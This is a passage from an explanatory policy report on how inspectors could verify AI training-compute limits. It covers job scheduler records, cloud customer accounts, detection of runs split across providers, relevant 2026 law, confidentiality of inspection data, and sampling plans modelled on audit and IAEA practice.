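| Total | | | 3,792,896 | 5.4 × 10^24 |

The total is under 10^25 FLOP if the program used 16-bit numbers, but just over if it used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization. The job name and the number of accelerators changed between run_a and run_b, so a search for identical jobs would have missed almost two-thirds of the accelerator time.

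Gaps between jobs are also normal. The team that trained the Salamandra language models had to submit a new job by hand after every error (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). Once other users had access to the cluster, each new job had to wait until enough machines were free. The report notes that Slurm users can avoid some of this manual work by making one job depend on another. Where users have done so, inspectors can use the dependency to link the jobs' records directly.

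Joined records may also count some training twice, because a restarted job repeats any steps since its last checkpoint. Hu and colleagues followed two large models in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, and one of them lost a substantial amount of work this way. The team arranged to save checkpoints more often before training the other. Accelerator-hours include both the lost steps and the repeats, whereas the shortcut based on parameters and tokens counts each step once.

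### Where joining fails

An inspector who joins every job with the same owner and storage path can overcount training. A research team may use the same account, image and storage for everything it does, including small experiments and tests of finished models. The total would then include evaluations, exploratory research that only teaches the staff something, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers. The Commission's guidelines don't require companies to count any of these.

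Inspectors can also miss links between jobs in the same run. An employee may leave and a colleague take over the run, or someone may rebuild the image after a software update. Teams also delete old checkpoints, which are the best evidence of lineage. An operator who wanted to hide a run could do all of this on purpose, or split the run among several customer accounts or sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Records from one of these sites would show only that site's share of the run.

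A long training run may not fit within the period under review. The Salamandra team expected its 40-billion-parameter model to take about 215 days. Such a run would overlap at least three 90-day quarters, and inspectors with one quarter's records would see less than half of it.

Sometimes the jobs don't form a single chain, because one checkpoint can be the starting point for several models and a team can combine several models into one. Meta averaged checkpoints at the end of Llama 3's pretraining, and later averaged models from different experiments. The European Commission wants companies to include the training compute of all the models they combine. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest for practical reasons, while acknowledging that a developer could use this to hide FLOP. If a developer combined ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the total would be 10^26 FLOP under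 the Commission's approach and 10^25 under Erben and colleagues' approach. Inspectors can't tell from the records which approach to use, so an agreement would have to define what counts as one run.

### Signs of training and inference

After joining the records, inspectors still need to identify what the work was. Training and inference tend to leave different patterns even when job names are ignored, mostly because they operate differently. Each pattern below has exceptions.

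| Feature | Training a large model | Serving a model to users | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One job on hundreds or thousands of accelerators | Many copies, each on one or a few machines | Small models train on a few accelerators |
| Duration | Days or weeks, in pieces | Copies run continuously or follow demand | Steady demand can keep a large service unchanged for weeks |
| Starts | All machines start together | Copies start at different times | An operator may launch a whole service at once |
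| Restarts | One failure can stop every machine | One failure usually stops one copy | Some software keeps a training job going after a failure |
| Storage | Large, regular checkpoint writes | Mostly reads weights when a copy starts | A service may save large amounts of generated text |

Size is the easiest feature to check. Erben and colleagues suggest that if a customer used tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for a certain length of time, this would be evidence of a large training run. They reason that inference does not need so many closely connected chips and can run more efficiently at smaller sites. But a company that has already built a large cluster may well use it for inference between training runs.

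Inspectors could not ignore small jobs. On Meta's research clusters, over 90% of jobs used less than one server, but these jobs accounted for less than 10% of GPU time. At the illustrative facility, 10% would be 21.6 million accelerator-hours, about three times what a 10^25 FLOP run needs. Coordinating a run across thousands of tiny jobs would be awkward and would require network traffic between supposedly unrelated machines.

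Restarts are more informative when inspectors look at their causes. In Acme's Kalos cluster, only 6.7% of evaluation jobs hit errors, and Hu and colleagues found that none of those errors were failures of GPUs or the links between them. If a long series of jobs each ended in a hardware fault on a different machine and then resumed at the same size, it looks much more like training than evaluation.

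Checkpoint writes are even stronger evidence of training, but inspectors would have to look for them in storage logs. Each Llama 3 checkpoint saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per GPU, and the writes came in bursts that briefly used all of the storage system's bandwidth. A chatbot service would have little reason to write that much data at regular intervals. Inspectors can also check these signs against measurements of power and network traffic, which do not depend on the operator's records in the same way.

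### Reinforcement learning and generated data

These patterns fit pretraining best. They are less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The process repeats with the updated model. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the accelerator time.

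An operator can run this work as one large job or use separate jobs to produce the attempts. A single large job's record will look like training, although its utilization may be quite different from that of pretraining. With separate jobs, the records may show many small, independent jobs beside a smaller training job. The small jobs could look just like jobs that serve customers. They regularly load new weights from the training job and send their outputs back to it, but a scheduler record normally shows neither.

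Simpler methods create the same problem. After pretraining Llama 3, Meta's team had the model write between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, used a reward model to choose the best, and trained on those. The team did six rounds of this and other training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains on generated data it has not made public must count the compute used to generate all of that data, including what it discarded. But it does not have to count the compute for evaluations, where a model also answers large numbers of prompts.

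The tenant from the first section, which ran a chatbot on 4,000 accelerators for three weeks, used about 2 million accelerator-hours, or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. If customers received the answers, none of this was training. If the tenant was producing private training data, all of it would count towards a model's total and use up more than a quarter of a 10^25 FLOP limit. The job records could be identical in both cases, because the cases differ only in where the answers went afterwards.

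Inspectors can't always separate workloads by measuring the chips more closely. Erben and colleagues point out that when several programs share a GPU, its utilization can't be measured for each one. They advise against rules that exclude particular training techniques, since companies might have to run the excluded work on separate hardware to track it. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless contain several such exclusions.

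### Identifying programs on supercomputers

Supercomputer centers have tried for years to identify programs from job data, mostly to understand how researchers use their machines. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) describes a system, used on machines funded by the US National Science Foundation, that compares each program file's location with patterns for 188 known applications. If the location is missing, the system takes the list of programs that ran on the machines, excludes common background programs, and picks the remaining program with the most separate processes.

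This works for well-known software. The analysts also developed a model that classified jobs with better than 90% accuracy. But 80 to 90% of the jobs that the patterns failed to identify were users' own code. AI developers often write their own training code, and many start it with Python, a general-purpose program that can also run inference. In those cases, an inspector would learn almost nothing from the location of the program file.

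Other researchers have looked at what programs do while they run. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) used passively collected processor, disk and network activity from a cloud system to train classifiers that recognized three applications with more than 90% accuracy. The applications were MCNP6 (which simulates the movement of particles such as neutrons), OpenFOAM (which simulates fluids) and CADO-NFS (which factors large numbers). This work is closer to an inspection because the researchers chose applications relevant to nuclear engineering and did not need to see users' data. However, telling three known applications apart is much easier than finding an unknown training program among thousands of jobs.

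*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) covers several other approaches to classifying applications. One research team built fingerprints from the messages sent between parts of a program, and another used statistics from over 700 system measurements. A third grouped jobs by counts of processor activity and found that the same application sometimes appeared in more than one group, presumably because its behavior depends on the task. The paper's own method avoids this problem by examining program files instead of program behavior, but inspectors could use it only if the operator gave them the files.

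These methods were built for users with little reason to disguise their work, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well they would work against an operator hiding a training run. At Kalos's rate, the illustrative facility would produce 400,000 records, and even a method that was 90% accurate would misclassify about 40,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying AI work from outside measurements, such as power use, would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive inspectors. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because inspectors could then run known workloads on the same machines and learn what each one looks like in the measurements.

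## What cloud customer accounts show and hide

The estimates in the previous section depend on inspectors getting job records from the operator. At a data center that rents out accelerators, the operator may not have any, because a tenant can run its own scheduler on the machines it rents. But the operator has the tenant's account, which includes a contract, a list of machines, invoices and details of who pays. These are good evidence of how many accelerators a tenant had and for how long, but poor evidence of what it did with them.

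### Who holds the job records

In a managed training service, the tenant supplies code and data, and the operator's software runs the job. A tenant that rents virtual machines gets simulated computers, which the operator's software runs on physical ones. In a bare-metal cluster, the tenant gets the physical machines and is responsible for all the software on them. Some companies lease an entire building and run it themselves. Others rent from a reseller, which has rented the machines from someone else. In this section, a provider is any company that rents out accelerators, whether or not it runs the building.

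The division below is typical, although contracts can change it.

| Kind of rental | What the operator or landlord usually holds | What the customer usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Managed training service | Account, job records, machine readings | Code, data and training logs, often in the operator's storage |
| Virtual machines | Account, start and stop times of each machine, some machine readings | Job records if it runs a scheduler, training logs |
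| Bare-metal cluster | Account, list of machines and dates, power and network readings | Job records, logs from inside the machines, training logs |
| Whole-building lease | Lease, electricity bills, perhaps a record of visitors | Nearly everything else |
| Resale | The reseller's account | The reseller holds the final customer's account, and the final customer may hold the job records |

Suppose the chatbot tenant from the first section rented its 4,000 accelerators as a bare-metal cluster of 500 machines. The operator might record only that the tenant held 500 machines from noon on July 1 to noon on July 22. Inspectors could calculate the 2 million accelerator-hours from that record, but they couldn't tell whether the tenant ran one job or 50,000. The operator might have no job records to give them, because those records could be only in the tenant's own Slurm database.

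The operator would still have some evidence of its own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that a provider keeps control of its network even when it rents out bare metal, and can measure power and the traffic between machines without access to the software inside them. But inspectors would have to get job records from the tenant. An agreement that covers only operators would therefore miss most of the detail at a bare-metal site, unless it also required operators to write record-keeping duties into their contracts with tenants.

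When a tenant leases a whole building, the tenant is in practice the operator, and the landlord may know little beyond the electricity bill. When customers resell access, the operator may not know who is using its machines. A 2026 law-firm advisory on Mondaq warns that data centers that merely host other companies' GPU servers can be liable under American export controls for restricted chips or sanctioned users in their buildings, even if these arrive through a tenant's own tenants. The advisory suggests that operators find out who owns each GPU, who uses it, and for what.

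American supercomputer licensing dealt with a similar problem. According to BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, applicants always had to identify any remote users, their locations, and how much computational access they would have. Applicants had to attach addenda to the safeguard plan if remote users could run any program, but a large company whose remote staff could only run certain business applications needed just a single plan. The same distinction would help with AI, since a customer with full control of a machine can train a model on it, while one who can only send questions to a finished chatbot can't.

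### What an account shows

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. Of these, record keeping is the easiest because providers already collect most of the data to bill customers and maintain the service. Verification takes more work because a provider would have to, for example, check a customer's identity or compare the customer's declared use with measurements of the machines.

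An account contains several kinds of record, and each is useful for something different.

| Record | Scale | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Little | When the customer signed up | Who the customer is, and sometimes who owns it |
| Contract | Type and maximum number of accelerators | Start and end of the rental | Sometimes a declared use |
| Reservation | Accelerators set aside and the network between them | Days or months booked | A very large, closely connected cluster suggests training |
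| Invoice | Machine-hours, and sometimes data moved in or out | Hours used in each billing period | Almost nothing |
| Payment | A rough check on the invoice | Date of the transfer | Who paid, which may not be the customer |
| Support ticket | Sometimes the number of machines with a fault | When the problem occurred | May describe the program that failed |
| Access log | Little | When and from where people logged in | Which staff or companies used the account |

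Invoices are the best evidence of how much computing power a customer rented, but the provider may still not know who really used it. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the number of hours or the hardware in its billing records, because the provider generates them. They are much less confident about identity data, since customers can falsify names, addresses and the apparent location of their computers. Tan (2026) also warns in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that shell companies can hide who owns a customer.

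Banks use a procedure called enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same for the few customers large enough to train the most advanced models. Such checks would be hard to justify for everyone who rents a few machines.

Support tickets are less systematic but may contain the most information about a job's purpose. If a tenant that supposedly runs a chatbot service writes that its job can't resume from a checkpoint after a machine failure, inspectors have good reason to ask what the job was. The absence of such a ticket means little, because a capable tenant may fix its own problems.

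Even without knowing a rental's purpose, inspectors can use invoices to calculate the most computation the tenant could have done. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget. The formula is the same one used for estimates from job records, but it counts every accelerator and hour in the rental. For the chatbot tenant, the earlier estimate was 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. At 60% utilization in the 8-bit format, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the tenant could not have exceeded a 10^25 FLOP limit on these machines.

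This would let inspectors set aside many tenants without seeing any job records. Under the same assumptions, a tenant needs about 2.3 million accelerator-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the illustrative facility has 216 million in a quarter, so no more than about 90 tenants could have used that much. Inspectors would still have to add up accounts from several quarters, because a run can span more than one, and they would need to know whether a tenant was also renting elsewhere.

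These checks work best when the tenant and the provider are separate companies. Each then has a financial reason to check the other's figures, since the tenant could be overcharged and the provider underpaid. But many leading AI developers run their own data centers or have close financial ties to a provider. Heim and colleagues warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. A company that is its own customer produces both the invoices and the scheduler records, so the invoices are no more independent than the records.

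### One run in several accounts

A tenant could stay below the limit at every provider and still exceed it in total. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction to avoid reporting rules. The pieces of a training run can run one after another, each continuing from the last one's partly trained weights, or at the same time, regularly exchanging updates. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expected providers to detect a single company posing as several customers. They also proposed an information-sharing mechanism to find customers who spread their purchases among providers.

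Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a training run split across accounts with one provider, because the provider can compare the accounts. Several providers would have to pool commercially sensitive data, which might also raise antitrust problems. But Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen limit makes splitting a run across providers impractical. If the limit is just above the compute used to train current models, and the next generation needs at least ten times as much, a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster.

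That argument depends heavily on where the limit is set. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so a 10^25 limit is well below the frontier. A developer could split a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP across only three providers and keep each piece under the limit. Each piece would take around 2% of the illustrative facility's quarterly capacity, and many more companies could host a piece of that size than could host an entire frontier run.

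*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find split runs from data that providers mostly have. The method uses four signals: the total operations in a job, the operations per second, the speed of the connections between machines, and the amount of data that separate clusters exchange.

Providers would first sort the jobs. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training, or if it exceeds set thresholds for total operations, operations per second and connection speed. An undeclared job that exceeds only one or two of these thresholds counts as potentially training, and the rest count as non-training. The thresholds have to be low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10^24 operations or more.

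The method then combines each customer's suspicious jobs. It adds up jobs that ran in sequence, then jobs that ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and finally both kinds together. If the combined total or rate exceeds its limit, the customer goes on a list for inspection. The rate matters because a customer can't lower it by dividing a run into consecutive pieces. Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time other developers would have moved on to newer models.

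They make five assumptions:

- fewer than ten providers can host frontier training
- providers can record the necessary measurements
- providers know who their customers are
- providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body
- customers want to finish a run within about 18 months

The assumption about reporting is the furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers do only part of this reporting, and that the main obstacle is getting countries to cooperate. The assumption about customer identity is also doubtful if shell companies can open accounts. Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through possible cases, and do not test it on customers' records.

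A low limit would also produce a long list. To complete 10^26 FLOP in three years, a customer would need about 2,700 of the illustrative facility's accelerators at 40% utilization. For 10^25 FLOP, it would need about 270, or 34 machines with eight accelerators each. A limit set at that lower rate would require inspectors to look at a large share of serious AI customers, including many that only serve finished models. The limit on total operations has the same problem. At the ratio Seferis and Fist suggest, inspectors would examine jobs of 10^23 FLOP or more, which is about 70,000 accelerator-hours. The illustrative facility could run about 3,000 jobs of that size in a quarter.

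### If providers can't identify training

Seferis and Fist call workload classification an important prerequisite for their defense against splitting. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier against deliberately disguised training. They write that the defense "collapses" if tenants can make training look like something else to the provider.

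That claim seems too strong for large pieces. Seferis and Fist sort jobs by size and speed and argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job, since the training still needs the same computation and communication. A disguised run would therefore remain on the list, but so would every large chatbot service. Inspectors would know which customers used a lot of compute, but they would need the customers' own job records or other evidence to find the ones that trained a model. The method would miss pieces small enough to fall below every threshold.

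Seferis and Fist accept that they would also miss a run whose pieces barely communicate, such as one that trains parts of a model separately and combines them at the end. Training methods have moved towards less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that such methods make parallel splitting significantly more feasible, and that providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information.

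Sending updates only every 38 minutes still produces a lot of traffic if the model is large. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. A group of machines that sent a full set of updates at that interval would send about 31 terabytes a day before compression. Some providers already meter data leaving their clusters, and the operator of a service that sends only text to its users would have trouble explaining that amount. Compression and less frequent updates would reduce the traffic, so data volume is a useful signal now but may not remain one.

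*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a more sceptical researcher, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. The published examples don't yet support such a broad conclusion. The paper cites startups that had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the lower limit.

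Inspectors would have other evidence if the technical signals failed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists financial and procurement intelligence, chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million under the restrictions of one proposed agreement, mostly for hardware, buildings and staff. Spending on that scale leaves purchase records. Renting is cheaper and leaves fewer of these records. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $14 million. Auditors could still look for a company whose payments to several providers add up to that amount.

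The paper also recommends coordinating inspections of suspected sites. With some newer training methods, a run can continue after losing a group of machines, so closing one site might not stop it. A visit to one provider could also alert the tenant, who could then delete its records at the others.

### The law in late 2026

When Heim and colleagues wrote, American law appeared to be moving toward their proposal. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also called for American providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. In early 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that providers and their foreign resellers run customer identification programs covering all foreign customers. Critics said this would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

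President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the identification rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, included limited steps toward restricting cloud access, but Tan notes that the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect.

American export controls still apply mainly to the chips themselves, because BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Chinese companies can legally rent advanced chips in other countries, including the United States. Tan cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center. Tan considers this far too few to train a new frontier model. But 2,300 chips supply about 5 million accelerator-hours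 in a quarter, which is 70% of what a 10^25 FLOP run needs on the older H100s, and Blackwell chips are faster. A separate deal gives China's Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider.

Congress may change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips, require licenses and impose penalties. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the House passed its own by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It was still before Congress on July 30, 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

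If the bill becomes law and BIS writes rules under it, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. That would improve the identity data in customer accounts, but it would not by itself require tenants to keep job records or let inspectors from other countries read them. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

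BIS can already attach conditions when it licenses chips for data centers abroad, but Tan writes that it has not historically used this power to restrict cloud customers. The usage logs and five-year records that BIS requires from approved foreign data centers are a step toward such restrictions, but they cover only operators in the approval program. Tan says BIS has few tools inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export.

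The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a provider may have a legal reason to delete names from old access logs. Heim and colleagues note that the GDPR places far fewer restrictions on data about companies, which would include most of an invoice. They also cite an EU requirement for data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as energy use and data traffic. Those totals could help check a whole site but not a particular tenant.

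China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. That is long enough for a quarterly inspection, but these logs need not include accelerator-hours or job records. None of these laws creates the shared reporting system that Seferis and Fist assume.

### Secrets in the records

Tenants have good reasons to resist inspection. A competitor who saw a tenant's job records could learn how often the tenant trains models, how many attempts fail, and perhaps when it will release its next model. The records also contain personal data. The invented record for run_a includes the username mlee, and access logs can show when and where an employee worked.

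Customers may also fear that governments would use inspections to spy. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to assist national intelligence work when directed, and American surveillance orders in 2022 that required Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Providers generally say that they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability. They could lose business if they were newly required to monitor them.

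An August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that this problem gets worse as verification improves. Its example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, much like the test rule. Inspectors might ask for chip inventories, utilization and network traffic to check that a run stayed below the limit. From the same data, they could also work out how quickly a country can bring more compute into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

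Even a series of quarterly totals could show the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and outages could show how reliable its machines are. An inspector who keeps the data can analyze it again years later with better AI. The essay compares this with the test ban negotiations of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each visit would have given some assurance about underground nuclear tests and some opportunity for espionage. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

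The essay is right about the trade-off, but inspectors could request records in stages. They could start with each tenant's total accelerator-hours, which reveal much less than its job records. At the illustrative facility, this would leave at most about 90 tenants to examine for a run by a single customer. Only those tenants would then need to provide job records, perhaps just for a sample of jobs. To find split runs, inspectors would still have to compare smaller customers across providers, where confidentiality is hardest to protect.

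The operator or tenant can protect sensitive information by redacting fields. To estimate FLOP, inspectors need run_a's accelerators and times but not its name or user. But to connect it to run_b, they may need the owner, container image and storage path. Replacing each name with a consistent code would keep the connections without showing the names. Seferis and Fist suggest codes for customers too, but two providers would have to use the same code for the same company, so someone would have to hold the list matching codes to names.

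Inspectors could instead read the full records on site and take away only agreed results. Without copies, they would find later analysis much harder and could not compare two providers' full records side by side. They would also have to trust that the operator's computer was showing them the real file.

An agreement can also restrict who reads the records. In the War on the Rocks proposal, a jointly run technical secretariat would receive narrowly defined records and ask for further access only when it had evidence of a violation. The proposal also requires "filterability", which means that the inspected side must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the essay, it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

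A more technical option is to let a computer check the records and release only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a data center, verified by both sides, that can run such checks without exposing the underlying data. According to the report, this data center, together with special-purpose hardware at the inspected sites, is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Both sides would first have to agree on who builds the data center and how each side inspects it.

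## Choosing which records to check

Even if a trusted computer keeps the records confidential, inspectors have to decide which ones to test. Testing one job thoroughly may mean finding its code, recovering old checkpoints and rerunning part of it. A large facility may produce millions of job records in a quarter, so inspectors would test a random sample. The sample size they need depends heavily on which set of records they draw from.

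### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose inspectors draw items at random from a population, such as all the job records for a quarter. A share f of the items belongs to a violation. When inspectors check one of those items, they have a chance q of discovering that something is wrong. Each draw then exposes the violation with probability f × q and misses it with probability 1 − fq. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − fq)^n. The chance of catching the violation at least once is therefore

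P = 1 − (1 − fq)^n.

Inspectors can rearrange this to find how many draws they need:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − fq).

If 10% of the items belong to a violation and checking such an item exposes it half the time, each randomly drawn item has a 5% chance of revealing the violation, and 59 draws give a 95% chance of detecting it.

The formula assumes that inspectors could draw the same item twice. In a small population, they would do better by skipping items they had already checked. If d of the N items belong to a violation and every check works, a good approximation is

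n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)).

If one tenant on a list of 90 broke the rules, the first formula gives a sample size of 269 draws, which is more than the number of tenants. The corrected formula gives 86.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies declarations of nuclear material, also uses an approximation. Krieger and Burr of the IAEA explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the agency considers the probability of finding at least one defective item, assuming that enough items are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of material, roughly what a bomb would need. An AI agreement could use its limit on training runs in the same way. Inspectors would set f to the share that the smallest forbidden run would take up.

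### Why equal chances work badly for jobs

Suppose a hidden 10^25 FLOP run accounts for 500 of the illustrative facility's one million job records, close to the 467 stretches into which interruptions divided 54 days of Llama 3's training. If each record has the same chance of selection, f is 0.0005. Even if every check works, inspectors need about 5,990 draws for a 95% chance of detection. The small-population correction only reduces this to about 5,970.

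Most of those draws would land on jobs too small to matter, since the typical job may last only a few minutes. The operator could also raise the number of draws inspectors need to nearly 12,000, either by running the same training as 250 longer jobs or by submitting another million two-minute jobs.

In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out that the sample-size formula commonly used for nuclear inspections at the IAEA assumes that all items in a group weigh the same, which is generally untrue to some extent. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes all the material from as few items as possible. Job records are an extreme case of unequal item size, because one may cover two minutes on a single accelerator and another five days on 4,096.

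### Drawing accelerator-hours instead

Auditors sample transactions of unequal size with monetary unit sampling, which draws individual dollars instead of whole transactions. Every dollar is a separate unit, so a $40 transaction contains 40 units, as the how-to site Dummies (2016) explains. A large transaction is more likely to enter the sample than a small one.

Inspectors could do the same with accelerator-hours. They would list the jobs with a running total of the hours, pick a random number up to the grand total, and check the job whose hours include that number. The first attempt at run_a covers 516,096 accelerator-hours, so it would be about 15 million times as likely to be picked as a two-minute job on one accelerator.

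The share f is now the run's share of the facility's accelerator-hours. At the illustrative facility, inspectors need the following number of draws for a 95% chance of detection:

| Chance that a check exposes the violation (q) | 10^26 FLOP run | 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 183 |
| 0.1 | 91 | about 920 |

Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard, one sample is more efficient than another if it meets the same objectives with fewer items. By that measure, sampling accelerator-hours is about 66 times as efficient as sampling job records for finding the 10^25 FLOP run. Sampling accelerator-hours also takes the same number of draws if the operator splits the run into 50,000 jobs, although a small piece may be harder to recognize, which lowers q.

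Splitting the run across sites lowers f. If ten identical facilities each did a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP run, the run would take up about 0.3% of their combined hours. Inspectors would have to treat the ten sites as one population and would need about 920 draws in total, or 92 per site.

Shavit (2023) reached broadly similar numbers in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* for a scheme in which inspectors sample chips. His formula has the same structure, where f is the share of the operator's chips that took part in the run and q is the chance that a chip saved evidence of it. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, he calculated that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP, and that 60 would be enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. His figure of 770 is higher than the 364 a year that ninety-one draws a quarter adds up to, largely because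 his inspectors take a new sample every 30 days.

He also estimated the staff needed to find a 10^25 FLOP run anywhere in the world. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit's calculation guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because evidence from early in a run doesn't show that the operator continued past the limit. Inspectors of job records would face the same problem if the agreement restricted only the size of a run, since an inspector who found one mislabeled hour would still have to trace the rest of the run. They would avoid it if the agreement made any false label a violation.

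### Jobs missing from the log

A deleted job has no accelerator-hours in the log, so inspectors cannot draw it. Auditors have the same difficulty with transactions that a company leaves out of its books. Monetary unit sampling selects recorded dollars, and AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* says auditors use separate procedures where omitted transactions are a concern. According to HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements, but an operator hiding a run would usually want to understate its accelerator-hours. Changing a job's recorded length from 100 hours to one would cut its chance of selection on each draw by about 99%.

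Inspectors can avoid this by drawing samples from the chip inventory and the calendar. With eight accelerators in each machine, the illustrative facility has 12,500 machines. A 90-day quarter has 2,160 hours, which gives 27 million cells, each covering one machine for one hour. If inspectors drew machine 7,312 between 3 and 4 a.m. on August 14, the operator would have to produce the record for that hour, which could be a job record, a repair ticket or a note that the machine was idle.

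A 10^25 FLOP run that uses whole machines takes up the same 3.25% of cells whether or not its jobs are in the log, so inspectors again need 91 draws when q = 1. For each cell that belongs to the hidden run, the operator has to either admit that it has no record or supply a false one, which inspectors can test like any other record.

Auditors also work in both directions between the books and the evidence. In vouching, they start from an entry in the books and look for evidence of it, which can reveal invented transactions. In tracing, they start from evidence, such as a delivery note, and look for the entry, which can reveal omitted transactions. In a data center, inspectors would vouch run_a's record by asking for the run's checkpoints. They would trace by starting from evidence such as a machine's health log, which shows a failure on the evening of July 11, and looking for the record of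 the job that the failure stopped. When inspectors draw a cell, they first trace it to a record and then vouch that record.

This method depends on a complete inventory, since inspectors can't draw a chip that isn't on the list. Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip's owner from the factory onward. Inspectors would check the serial number of each chip they draw against the directory, and this check would also show whether the owner had secretly sold the chip. The operator also has to finalize its records before it learns which cells inspectors have drawn, for example by giving inspectors a commitment to those records.

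### What inspectors would ask for

If a draw falls on an hour in the middle of run_a, inspectors would ask for the job's configuration, which contains settings such as model size and the amount of data per training step. They would also ask for the exact code version, the container image, the training log for that hour, and the checkpoints saved before and after it.

Inspectors can do some checks without re-executing any of the job. The size of the model in the checkpoint should match the configuration, and the step numbers in the log should match those in the checkpoints. Inspectors can also multiply the number of steps by the FLOP per step to see whether 4,096 accelerators could have done that much work in an hour. An operator who invented the job in a hurry would probably get something wrong, but one who prepared the files carefully could make them all agree. Inspectors would therefore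 need to re-execute part of the job.

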